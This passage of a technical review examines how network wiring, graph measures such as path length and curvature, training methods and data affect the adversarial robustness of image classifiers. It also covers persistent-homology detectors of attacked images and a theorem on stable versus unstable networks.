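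The top ImageNet entry used *MIMIR* (2023), a method that pre-trains a transformer to fill in hidden parts of attacked images. It nearly tied with the second-placed Swin-L, leading by 0.12 points, or 6 of the 5,000 test images. Swin-B trained with the same method scored 55.90%, slightly below the other team's Swin-B. So there is no sign in the ranking that this pre-training beats other good recipes.

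### Attacks that fool one design and not another

Two designs can have similar robust accuracy and still fail on different inputs. In March 2026, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues tested this outside image classification in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. They trained four network designs in the same way to stand in for a physical simulation, predicting pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 input values. All four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on clean test data.

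For each design, the researchers searched for changes to a single input value that shifted the prediction by more than 30%, then applied the successful changes to the other three designs. Only 2% to 36% of the changes worked on another design. The rates were lowest for changes found for S-DeepONet, which reads most of its inputs as a sequence. Those changes worked on the other designs 2% to 6% of the time, compared with 83% when the researchers applied them to S-DeepONet again.

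Low transfer doesn't make any of the designs robust, since each one failed under attacks computed for it. If image classifiers behave the same way, that is another reason to distrust Kotyan and Vargas's test on ready-made images. Roy and colleagues' figures don't include comparisons between copies of one design trained from different starting weights, so some of the mismatch could come from the weights instead of the wiring.

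## Graph measures of wiring and of signal flow

A transformer and a convolutional network differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference in robustness to any one feature. Some researchers instead treat a network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and describe its wiring with a few numbers. They can then generate many wirings, train a network on each and check whether those numbers correlate with robustness. Others study activation graphs, which also depend on the trained weights and the input.

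### Four measures on a small graph

Suppose four nodes, A to D, have four edges between them. In one wiring, A, B and C form a triangle and D connects only to C. In another, the four nodes form a ring.

- **Density** is the number of edges divided by the number possible. Four nodes can have six edges, so both wirings have a density of 4/6, or about 0.67. Guo and colleagues used the same fraction for the operations in a cell.
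- **Average path length** is the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. In both wirings, four pairs are one step apart and two pairs are two steps apart, which gives 8/6, or about 1.33.
- **Average eccentricity** is the distance from a node to the node farthest from it, averaged over all nodes. It is 1.75 for the triangle with a tail and 2 for the ring.
- **The clustering coefficient** is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that also share an edge, averaged over all nodes. It is 0 for the ring. In the other wiring it is 1 for A and B, 1/3 for C and 0 for D, an average of 0.58.

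You, Leskovec and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure of Neural Networks*, linked path length and clustering to clean accuracy. To turn a graph into a network, they split the units of every layer into 64 groups, one for each node, and used the same graph at every layer. A group sends its signals to the same group in the next layer and to the groups whose nodes share an edge with its own. A complete graph, which has every possible edge, gives an ordinary fully connected network. Sparser graphs give networks with fewer weights, so the researchers widened the layers until every network needed the same number of multiplications, to within 0.5%.

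Jiaxuan You and colleagues trained 3,942 graphs as five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds each. The complete graph misclassified 33.34% of clean test images and the best graph 32.05%, though part of the best graph's lead is probably luck. A safer figure is the 32.50% error for graphs with path lengths of 1.82 to 2.28 and clustering of 0.43 to 0.50, which did well in every type of network they tried. Wiring therefore improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a little under one percentage point. On ImageNet, the best of about 50 graphs beat the complete graph by 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on the type of network. They didn't test any of these networks against adversarial attacks.

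### Random graphs under attack

Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021), in *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks*, built neural networks from 100 random graphs and then attacked the networks. To make each graph, they arranged nodes in a ring, joined each node to its nearest neighbours and then moved each edge to a random place with a set probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Each node became one of a network's 250 to 500 hidden units. To prevent loops, they numbered the nodes and pointed every edge from the lower number to the higher. Every pixel fed every unit with no incoming edge, and every unit with no outgoing edge fed the output.

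The researchers trained each graph on MNIST with six ways of drawing the starting weights, which produced 600 networks. They averaged the six results for each graph, so the correlations use at most 100 data points. The networks classified clean digits about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure similar to accuracy) between 96.6 and 97.8. The team attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.1 and with the one-pixel attack, which searches for a single pixel whose replacement changes the label. They ran the one-pixel attack on only 100 images. For FGSM, they also increased the attack size in steps and recorded the size at which each image first fooled the network.

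This table gives the main rank correlations. A positive number means less robustness in the two error columns and more robustness in the middle column.

| Property of the network | Errors under FGSM | FGSM size needed to fool it | Errors under one-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.16 | 0.43 | −0.58 |
| Density | 0.32 | −0.17 | 0.29 |
| Average path length | −0.15 | −0.30 | not listed |
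| Average eccentricity | not listed | not listed | 0.33 |

With 100 graphs, a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2 could easily be chance. Networks with denser graphs tended to make more errors under both attacks, while networks with more weights tended to resist attack better. The results for path length conflict: networks with longer paths made slightly fewer errors under FGSM, but smaller perturbations were enough to fool them. The paper's text gives some of these correlations the opposite sign from its table. The table's signs fit the paper's conclusion that sparser graphs gave more robust networks.

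The number of weights is probably a poor measure of how the hidden units are wired. The networks had 50,000 to 91,000 weights, but a graph of 500 units has at most about 10,000 edges under the settings used. Most of the weights must therefore be in the first layer, where each unit without an incoming edge receives all 784 pixels. Sparser graphs have more such units, so the benefits of more weights and of lower density could both come from having more units connected directly to the image.

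A second experiment supports this reading. Ben Amor and colleagues randomly removed connections between the hidden units of one fully connected network in 20 steps, retraining it between steps. They left the first layer whole. Robustness fell as density fell, with a correlation of −0.62 between density and errors under the one-pixel attack. In the random graphs, this correlation had the opposite sign. Each step changes density, path length and the number of weights together, so we can't tell from these 20 points which of them matters. The researchers say they tested too few networks, with too many inconsistencies, to draw strong conclusions.

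### Entropy and curvature of the wiring

*Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks* (Waqas, Farooq and colleagues, 2022) used the method of You and colleagues to turn 54 graphs into networks of several types, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and CW. It described each graph by its topological entropy, which measures how quickly the number of possible routes grows as the routes get longer. If every node has k connections, the entropy is the natural logarithm of k. In a complete graph of 64 nodes, each node has 63 connections, so the entropy is about 4.1. Entropy therefore rises with density, although graphs of equal density can differ slightly in entropy.

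On ImageNet, the 54 versions of ResNet-18 averaged 66.0% clean accuracy, 22.8% under PGD and 16.8% under CW. Entropy had a correlation of 0.73 with clean accuracy, 0.69 with PGD accuracy and 0.85 with CW accuracy. Since entropy correlates with clean accuracy about as strongly as with PGD accuracy, these correlations alone don't show that higher entropy protects a network. Higher entropy might only make the network a better classifier.

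Entropy seems to track robustness itself as well as clean accuracy, but the effect is about one point. The reported spread among the 54 networks is 0.62 points for clean accuracy, 1.39 for PGD and 1.54 for CW. If these are standard deviations, a graph one standard deviation higher in entropy had on average about 0.5 points more clean accuracy, 1.0 more under PGD and 1.3 more under CW. If networks kept a fixed share of their clean accuracy under attack, the difference under PGD would be less than 0.2 points.

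The attacks were also weak. FGSM at ε = 0.002, about half a colour step, left 11.0% accuracy, and PGD left twice that. At larger perturbations, accuracy would probably be too low to rank most ordinarily trained networks.

Layer type had a much larger effect than the choice of graph. Fully connected networks built from the 54 graphs averaged 66.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 33.6% under PGD. Convolutional networks built from the same graphs averaged 84.2% and 8.1%. Waqas and colleagues attribute the fragility of the convolutional networks to weight sharing and shift invariance, an explanation that agrees with Singla and colleagues' experiments. The comparison between layer types is rough because their clean accuracies differ so much.

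Waqas and colleagues also used Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which gives each edge a number. Imagine one kilogram of sand spread evenly over the neighbours of node u, which someone has to move so that it lies evenly over the neighbours of node v. The cost W is the average distance that the sand travels, and the curvature of the edge between u and v is

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W}{d(u,v)}$$

where d(u,v) is the length of the shortest route between them. In a triangle with edges of length 1, half the sand already lies on the shared neighbour and the other half moves one step, so W = 0.5 and the curvature is 0.5. Now suppose that u and v each have two further neighbours and that the edge between them is the only bridge. A third of the sand has to travel three steps and the rest moves one step, so W = 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3. Negative curvature marks a bottleneck.

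Network scientists treat positive curvature as a sign of robustness because it is associated with redundant routes. *Network curvature as a hallmark of brain structural connectivity* lists several reasons for linking curvature to robustness but stresses that the link is "an extrapolation, not a theorem". Redundant routes help a network tolerate damage, which is different from resisting adversarial attacks.

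### Two ways to rewire a sparse network

*Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (Sulyok, Palla and colleagues, 2026) studies damage to the network. Its networks have three hidden layers of 1,000 units and a fully connected output layer. Each hidden layer has 1% of its possible incoming connections, which makes about 28,000 across the three layers instead of 2.8 million. After every pass through the training data, the training program deletes the weakest connections and adds an equal number of new ones. It places the new connections either at random or by a rule called CH3L3, which predicts from the current wiring where a missing connection is most likely to belong.

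On four sets of small greyscale images, including MNIST, the two rules ended at nearly the same clean accuracy, although CH3L3 got there sooner. It had a slight final lead on only one set. The researchers then damaged the trained networks without retraining them:

- When they removed the weakest connections first, both kinds of network lost little accuracy until about 80% were gone. Randomly rewired networks held up better on all four image sets.
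- When they removed connections at random, CH3L3 networks held up slightly better on three sets and equally well on the fourth.
- When they removed the strongest connections first, both kinds collapsed after losing a few per cent.
- When they added noise to the weights, accuracy fell quickly in both. The paper contradicts itself about which kind resisted better, naming CH3L3 in its results and random rewiring in its discussion.

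Sulyok and colleagues varied only the rewiring rule, and they attribute the differences to the sizes of the weights each rule produced. Random rewiring left more connections of medium to large weight, roughly 0.2 to 1. Removing the weakest connections first preserves more of these useful connections than removing connections at random. The researchers did not compare graph measures of the final wirings, so path length or clustering could also have contributed.

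The abstract lists "adversarial attack" among the tests, but none of the tests changes an input image. Network scientists often use "attack" for deliberately removing the most important nodes or edges, and removing the strongest connections first fits that meaning. These results therefore give no information about adversarial examples. Running PGD on the same trained networks would provide some and take little compute.

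### From one image to a graph

In an activation graph, the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the product of the sending unit's output and the connection's weight. A unit that outputs 2 along a weight of −0.5 gives its edge a strength of 1. Because outputs depend on the image, each image produces its own graph on the same set of edges.

To compare such graphs, several researchers use persistent homology, a method that follows how the separate pieces of a graph merge as edges appear. Suppose that an image produces four edges between six units: A–B with strength 9, C–D with 8, B–C with 3 and E–F with 1. The method starts with no edges and adds the strongest first:

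1. At strength 9, A–B appears and the first piece is born.
2. At 8, C–D appears as a second, separate piece.
3. At 3, B–C joins the two pieces. The younger one dies, which the method records as the point (8, 3).
4. At 1, E–F appears. Nothing ever joins it to the rest.

The persistence diagram records all births and deaths. This one has three points, one for a piece that was born at 8 and died at 3, and two for pieces that never died. If a changed image sent a signal of 7 along B–C, the second piece would die at 7, and its point, (8, 7), would be so short-lived that it would usually count as noise. If the image sent no signal along B–C, the graph would stay in three pieces. The diagram summarises how the signal spreads but doesn't record which units are involved, so quite different graphs can have the same diagram.

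### Detecting attacked images

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, applied this to a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. They kept the strongest 1% of edges in each layer and extracted the long-lived pieces. Attacked images produced pieces with more edges, so their best detector flagged any image whose edge count was unusually high compared with clean training images. On 450 clean images and 450 attacked with CW, it classified 96.9% correctly when the attack was just strong enough to change the label, and 98.4% when the attack was designed to produce a confident wrong label.

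The result depended heavily on the minimum lifetime of a piece. Halving this setting from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the number of missed attacks from 10 to 158 out of 450.

*Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks* (Gebhart and Schrater, 2019), a later paper by the same pair, covered several small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In one network, the long-lived pieces contained on average 1,825 units for clean images, 3,433 for images attacked with PGD, and 3,387 for images with random noise increased until the network made a mistake. A large graph therefore seems to indicate an unusual image, whether or not it was attacked. A second statistic, which reflects how tightly connected the pieces are, did separate PGD images (0.46) from clean ones (0.82) and noisy ones (0.85).

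Gebhart and Schrater also trained a simple classifier on clean images to predict an image's class from which edges appeared in its graph. It recovered the true class of 75% to 96% of the PGD images, depending on the network, although the networks had misclassified all of them. The attack evidently changes the final label while leaving much of the evidence for the right one inside the network. Gebhart and Schrater conclude that fragility is partly due to the architecture "per se", but their experiments don't test this because they don't compare the robustness of different architectures.

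### Edges that training barely changed

Computing a persistence diagram from every edge of a large network takes too long, so in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob kept only some edges. A trained network usually has far more weights than it needs, and they chose edges based on the hypothesis that signals from clean images travel along a few well-trained "highway" edges, while signals from adversarial images also travel along edges that training barely changed.

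For each connection, they subtracted the size of the starting weight from the size of the trained weight, and kept the connections with the lowest results. They kept 2.5% of the connections for an MNIST network and 30% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where they used only the last convolutional and fully connected layers. The selection is the same for every image, so the graphs of two images differ only in the strengths of their edges. On MNIST, the diagrams of clean and attacked images already differed in the number of points.

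For harder image sets, they measured the distance between whole diagrams and trained a detector on clean images alone. They compared it with two established detectors. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) estimates the number of directions in which activations near an image spread out. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's activations are from a class average, relative to the normal spread. This table gives the results for a ResNet trained on photographs of house numbers, against PGD at ε = 0.01. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing scores 0.5.

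| Detector | Trained on clean images only | Trained on attacked images too |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 0.873 | 0.884 |
| LID | 0.776 | 0.835 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 | 0.772 |

The diagrams also did better than both rivals on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and tied on CIFAR-10, but they did worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, neither the diagrams nor LID did much better than guessing against CW or the Boundary attack, which uses only the labels that the network returns. CIFAR-100 was also a weaker test of the hypothesis because the team used a pretrained network without having its starting weights, so they kept the connections with the smallest final weights instead.

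On CIFAR-10, detection worked better with the barely trained edges than with the well-trained ones. This directly supports the hypothesis and shows that the barely trained edges carry information about attacks. It doesn't show whether they make the network vulnerable, and the natural way to test that is to remove them.

Goibert and colleagues give a theoretical argument for pruning, which means deleting connections. In a ReLU network, the gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is a sum over the active paths between them, as in the proof of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Pruning leaves fewer paths and so fewer terms in the sum. But the terms can be positive or negative, so deleting some can make the sum larger. The argument also assumes that the remaining weights keep their size, but retraining after pruning could enlarge them.

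Goibert and colleagues pruned an MNIST network and report that removing some of these edges might help it resist PGD, and that 67% is a promising amount to remove. Ben Amor and colleagues found that pruning made their MNIST network less robust, but they removed connections at random, including well-trained ones. Goibert and colleagues describe earlier research on sparsity and robustness as inconclusive, and their own experiment on one small network doesn't settle the question.

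Their detector does little to show how robust a network is, because it worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on ordinary ones. The team considers this a strength, since it suggests that successful attacks on robust networks also use barely trained edges. But if attacks leave the same kind of trace in robust and fragile networks, finding that trace doesn't help distinguish them.

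### Neural Ricci curvature

A measure of bottlenecks in signal flow might be better at rating how vulnerable networks are. Tan, Sia and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature*, adapted Ollivier–Ricci curvature to a trained network processing one image. They expected an edge with negative curvature, on which many signals depend, to be a weak point.

Their graph starts from the trained weights and gives each edge a length of 1 divided by its weight, so strong connections are short. It drops every edge from a unit that outputs zero for the image. The curvature calculation can't handle a mixture of positive and negative weights, so they discard the negative ones and scale down the positive ones to keep the total signal the same. Suppose three units each output 1 and feed the same unit through weights of 4, 2 and −2. The total signal is 4, but the positive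 weights add up to 6. Multiplying them by 4/6 gives weights of about 2.67 and 1.33, and lengths of 0.375 and 0.75.

Tan and colleagues trained two fully connected architectures on MNIST, each in three ways, and one convolutional network with standard training. They grouped test images by the largest attack each could withstand, then gave each group a score that rises with the number of negatively curved edges.

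| Network and training | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.03 | Score, images that withstand 0.03 | Score, images that withstand 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, ordinary | 51.7% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Two layers, weight decay | 85.1% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Two layers, adversarial | 84.5% | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Four layers, ordinary | 47.1% | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Four layers, weight decay | 80.1% | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| Four layers, adversarial | 86.2% | 1.55 | 1.55 |
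| Convolutional, ordinary | 93.9% | 3.60 | 3.73 |

Within a fully connected network trained without attacks, images that withstand larger attacks have fewer negatively curved edges, as Tan and colleagues predicted. The trend disappears after adversarial training and in the convolutional network. They suggest that the convolutional network's units have too few connections for the trend to show clearly.

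They also conclude that more robust networks have fewer such edges, but their own results contradict this. Adversarial training made both layouts far more robust and raised the score. Weight decay raised the two-layer network's accuracy under PGD by 33 points but hardly changed the score. Training the networks to have fewer negatively curved edges, as Tan and colleagues propose, could therefore move them away from the pattern that adversarial training produces.

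The same table shows how much such measures depend on the weights. The two-layer rows have identical wiring, but their scores range from 1.01 to 1.28. *A unified approach of detecting phase transition in time-varying complex networks* reports a related effect within a single training run, using a different version of curvature. More edges exceeded moderate levels of curvature during the first 15 passes through the data, but fewer did between passes 25 and 90. The paper describes these as changes in network topology, although only the weights changed and the designer's layout stayed the same.

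*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) also measures curvature, but on a graph whose nodes are images of one class and whose edges link images that a trained network represents in similar ways. Higher average curvature correlated with better accuracy on data unlike the training set. This result concerns what the network learned, not its wiring or its vulnerability to deliberate attacks.

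An experiment on activation graphs could still provide evidence about the wiring. It would train several designs with several random seeds each, then compare how much the graphs differ between designs with how much they differ between seeds of one design. If the differences between designs were much larger and tracked robust accuracy, the graphs would reveal an effect of structure. None of these studies made that comparison.

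### Attackers who know about the detector

Detection might still be useful as a defence, but these detectors have not yet been tested against the hardest kind of attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and searches for a change to the image that fools both it and the classifier. Gebhart and Schrater cite a review in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and accept its finding that detectors are especially weak when the attacker knows how they work. Yet they write that they "cannot envision" an attacker with full knowledge of the network doing much harm to their own detector.

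Every birth and death in a persistence diagram is the strength of one edge, which is an activation multiplied by a fixed weight. An attacker can therefore calculate how each point in the diagram moves as the pixels change. Adding a penalty for the distance between the image's diagram and those of clean images would make an ordinary PGD attack target both the classifier and the detector. This attack might need a larger change to the image, and the size of the increase would be a fair measure of how much protection the detector adds.

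Goibert and colleagues tested more kinds of attack than Gebhart and Schrater did, including attacks computed on other copies of the network. All of these attacks targeted only the classifier, so the published detection scores apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

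## The same wiring with different weights

Retraining a network changes its activation graphs even though every connection stays in place. It can also raise robust accuracy from zero to about two thirds.

### One network under different training

RobustBench lists many versions of the wide residual network WRN-28-10, which different teams trained in different ways. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for four of them.

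| Training of WRN-28-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| A fast form of adversarial training, no additional images | 92.80% | 29.35% |
| Adversarial, with 10 million synthetic images | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Adversarial, with 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% | 67.73% |

The ordinary network and the one trained with 10 million synthetic images differ by 1.1 points in clean accuracy and by 64 points in robust accuracy. They have the same wiring, so wiring can't explain the gap. The leaderboard usually gives only a network's depth and width, so two entries may still differ in a detail such as the activation function, but the largest effect of an activation function in the matched tests described earlier was 9 points.

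The loss of clean accuracy is small partly because the robust network was trained on synthetic images that the ordinary network didn't have. *VanillaBench* pairs each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, or a close substitute, and finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces clean accuracy.

Training a network to be robust doesn't guarantee that it will be. A WRN-28-10 trained with ClusTR, a method published as a defence, had 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

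### Which layers hold the difference

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the weights responsible for adversarial vulnerability. They split four networks (VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) into six modules each, cutting where the network reduces the image's resolution. They trained each whole network either ordinarily or adversarially, then froze some modules, reset the others to random weights and trained the reset modules with the other method. They attacked each resulting hybrid network with 200-step PGD.

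On CIFAR-10, a hybrid network was robust only if its early modules had adversarial training. Retraining just the late modules of an ordinary network on attacked images didn't make it robust. Ordinary retraining of just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network destroyed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. When the cut between the two kinds of training moved through ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

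Siddiqui and Breuel's results on larger images do not fully support their conclusion that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. On Imagenette, which has ten classes of ImageNet photographs at full resolution, the later modules mattered more than on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet dataset, the middle modules of ResNet-50 also played a major part. Clean accuracy was also affected, dropping suddenly when adversarial retraining of ResNet-18 reached one of the later modules.

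They also compared the activations that clean and attacked images produced inside the networks. In ordinary networks, the two sets differed from the first block onwards and hardly overlapped by the fourth. In adversarially trained networks, the two sets nearly coincided. So when an ordinary network is attacked, its early layers pass on activations unlike those its later layers received in training.

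This seems to conflict with Gebhart and Schrater, who used the activation graphs of fooled networks to recover the true class of most attacked images. But their attack targeted only the original network, not the classifier that took the graphs as input. Siddiqui and Breuel attacked every retrained network directly, which is a harder test of whether later layers can repair the damage.

### The same task with altered images

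The weights also depend on the training images, and robustness is surprisingly sensitive to how those images look. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the contrast of every CIFAR-10 image, then trained and tested networks on the altered set. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the new value is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

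where p is the saturation level. At p = 2 nothing changes. Higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, and lower ones pull them towards mid-grey. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at level 8 and 0.52 at level 1. People can still recognise the objects.

The network was always WRN-28-4, and the attack was 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training: clean | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: PGD |
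|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

The clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks stays within about 2 points, while robust accuracy varies by 46 points. The clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks changes by up to 8 points, but these changes don't match those in robust accuracy. Smoothing the sharp edges of MNIST digits lowered robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 95.1% to 83.1%, while the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks stayed at about 99%.

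This is probably partly because the attack size stays fixed while the contrast changes. Values of 0.5 and 0.6 differ by 0.1 in the original image and by 0.33 at level 8. An attack of 8/255, or about 0.03, covers nearly a third of the first difference and less than a tenth of the second. Ding and colleagues found that robustness rose with the distance between classes, but distance didn't fully explain the differences in robustness. When they shrank the contrast of ordinary and purely black-and-white MNIST digits until the classes were as close together as in the smoothed set, robust accuracy was 94.9% on the ordinary digits and 98.5% on the black-and-white ones, compared with 89.6% on the smoothed ones.

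A simple example in the same paper shows that data can make even a perfect classifier fragile. Each input has d values, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5. An attack of size ε can flip the classifier's output only if that value lies within ε of 0.5, which happens for a share 2ε of inputs. In another task, the label depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5. An attacker can shift the average by moving every value a little, and the vulnerable share is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the vulnerable share is 6% in the first task and at least 92% in the second. Any network that solves the second task perfectly has this weakness, regardless of its wiring.

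Ding and colleagues worry that a company could compare several architectures on one set of images and then misjudge their robustness on slightly different ones. The absolute robustness figures would be unreliable, but the ranking of the designs may be more reliable, since the adversarially trained designs in NAS-Bench-201 ranked similarly on three image sets.

### Lower minima and noisy signals

Training can end at different weights even when the data and the objective stay the same. In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) used search methods from computational chemistry to find 763 minima of one small network, each a set of weights that no small adjustment can improve. The network had three hidden layers of 25 units and classified 150 iris flowers into three species from four measurements.

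For each minimum, Wang, Gu and colleagues let the measurements vary by up to a set fraction of their range, 10% in the main results. A verification program then found the lowest and highest values that each of the three outputs could reach. They multiplied the three output ranges together to get the network's sensitivity. Minima with a lower training loss tended to have lower sensitivity, and the researchers infer that these minima are probably more robust.

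That inference is weak. Doubling a network's outputs makes this measure eight times larger without changing any predicted label, so it can't substitute for accuracy under attack. They also found that sensitivity rose and fell irregularly during ordinary training, so training longer doesn't dependably reduce it.

They therefore trained with a loss that also penalized sensitivity. On MNIST, with changes of up to 5% of the pixel range, the share of test digits whose label an attack might change fell from 96.55% to 12.62% for the same small convolutional network. Clean error rose from 0.92% to 2.26%. The shares are upper limits because they count every digit whose label the method couldn't guarantee, and its estimates are sometimes far too pessimistic. Some of the improvement may come from the network becoming easier to verify rather than harder to attack.

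Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, kept the connections fixed and added random noise to the signals. They trained a network of three convolutional and three fully connected layers on Fashion-MNIST, then recorded how attacks shifted the activations of its second layer. They added noise to those activations, with the most variance in the directions the attacks had shifted them. They froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest on clean images.

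Under APGD at ε = 0.16 (about 41/255), the network without noise had 0% accuracy. Equal, independent noise in every unit raised this to 4%, and the shaped noise raised it to 33%. These are averages of ten runs. Stronger noise reduced clean accuracy, and adversarial training worked better than shaped noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 compared with 57%.

Random noise can also cause gradient masking. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did less damage than the gradient-based APGD, so the usual warning sign of masking is absent. An attack that averaged its gradient over many draws of the noise would be a harder test. Noise gave the most protection in the convolutional layers, which agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding about early layers.

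### A theorem about one architecture

All these experiments found different robustness in networks that share a structure. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, proved that the difference can be as large as possible between two networks that both make no errors. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network has n input values, at least 2n units in its first hidden layer and at least one unit in every later one.
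- Its activation function is flat up to some threshold and strictly rising or falling beyond it. ReLU qualifies.
- The output is 1 or 0, depending on whether a final sum reaches zero.
- The loss compares this output with the correct label for each data point separately, and is zero only when they match.
- There are two classes, and a minimum distance separates every point of one from every point of the other.

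For any such architecture, Bastounis and colleagues construct infinitely many data distributions on which two kinds of network exist. Both label all training and test data correctly, but one is stable on all of the data, while the other is unstable on nearly half of it, where almost any tiny change to an input flips its label.

Suppose the inputs in this construction have 100 values each. Class 1 consists of the points whose values are all either +0.1 or −0.1. Points in class 0 have the same length as those in class 1, but at least one of their values lies beyond ±0.2. A network with 200 hidden ReLU units can use two units to check each value, one that turns on if the value is too high and another that turns on if it is too low. The network outputs 1 if all 200 units are off.

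With a limit of 0.1, the network labels every point correctly, but each point of class 1 sits exactly on the boundary. A small random change to such a point keeps its label only if it moves all 100 values inwards, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. In a sample of 10,000 points, there is a probability above 99.9% that this network is unstable on at least 4,800. With a limit of 0.15, the network also labels every point correctly, and no change with an L2 norm below 0.05 flips any label.

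The two networks have identical weights and differ only in the constant each hidden unit adds to its sum. Dividing all the weights and constants by 1,000 changes no label but shrinks the difference between the constants from 0.05 to 0.00005. So a stable network can be arbitrarily close to an unstable one.

The theorem rules out any general claim that an architecture of this kind makes accurate networks robust or fragile. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had left open whether the stable network needed a different architecture. The theorem also shows that neither zero error on test data nor small weights prove stability.

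The theorem doesn't establish which of the two networks training would find. The points of class 1 lie exactly on a decision boundary here, which real images rarely do. The loss in the theorem depends only on the final label, while the losses people use in practice keep falling as the scores for the two classes move apart, so they may well favour the stable network. Bastounis and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy, though checking every small change around every point takes a great deal of computation when n is large.

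The stable network would fail in the same way if the points of class 1 had values of ±0.15 instead of ±0.1, so its robustness depends on both the weights and the data.

### Where structure sets a limit

The construction needs two hidden units per input value, and a narrower network might be unable to represent the stable solution. So the theorem doesn't rule out that structure limits what training can achieve. Ding and colleagues found such a limit when they varied the width of their 28-layer network. They adversarially trained each version on the original CIFAR-10 images and attacked both the training and test images.

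| Widening factor | Ordinary training: clean | PGD, training images | PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.4% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 43.2% |

The narrowest network couldn't resist attacks even on the images it trained on, so it was probably too small. The widest resisted them on 90% of its training images but on only 43% of new ones. Its structure allowed weights that fit the attacked training set, but their robustness generalized poorly to new images. More data helps with that, as the gains from synthetic images show.

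Some structural limits remain however much data a network is trained on. In Singla and colleagues' two-dot example, no choice of weights makes the shift-invariant linear classifier as robust as a fully connected network. Nobody has measured how close practical image classifiers come to such limits.

### The two spreads side by side

A fair comparison needs pairs of networks that differ in training and pairs that differ in structure, all with some protection against attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) supplies several such pairs, because it tests 17 RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With so few images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Huang, Wang and colleagues narrowed the last stage of ResNet-50 and widened the whole network to keep the number of parameters the same.

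The attacks in the table are at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The first figure in each cell is for the less robust network.

| What differs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, no additional images | 86.11%, 85.32% | 41.47%, 58.04% (AutoAttack) | RobustBench |
| Training: Swin-B on ImageNet | 75.3%, 79.1% | 38.8%, 53.1% (AutoAttack) | *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* |
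| Structure: PreActResNet-18 and WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, 100 million synthetic images | 87.35%, 88.74% | 58.50%, 66.10% (AutoAttack) | RobustBench |
| Structure: XCiT transformers with 26 and 104 million parameters on ImageNet | 74.5%, 75.8% | 43.1%, 49.6% (AutoAttack) | *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* |
| Structure: ResNet-50 on ImageNet, width moved to earlier stages | 55.45%, 56.63% | 30.48%, 31.14% (PGD) | Huang, Wang and colleagues |

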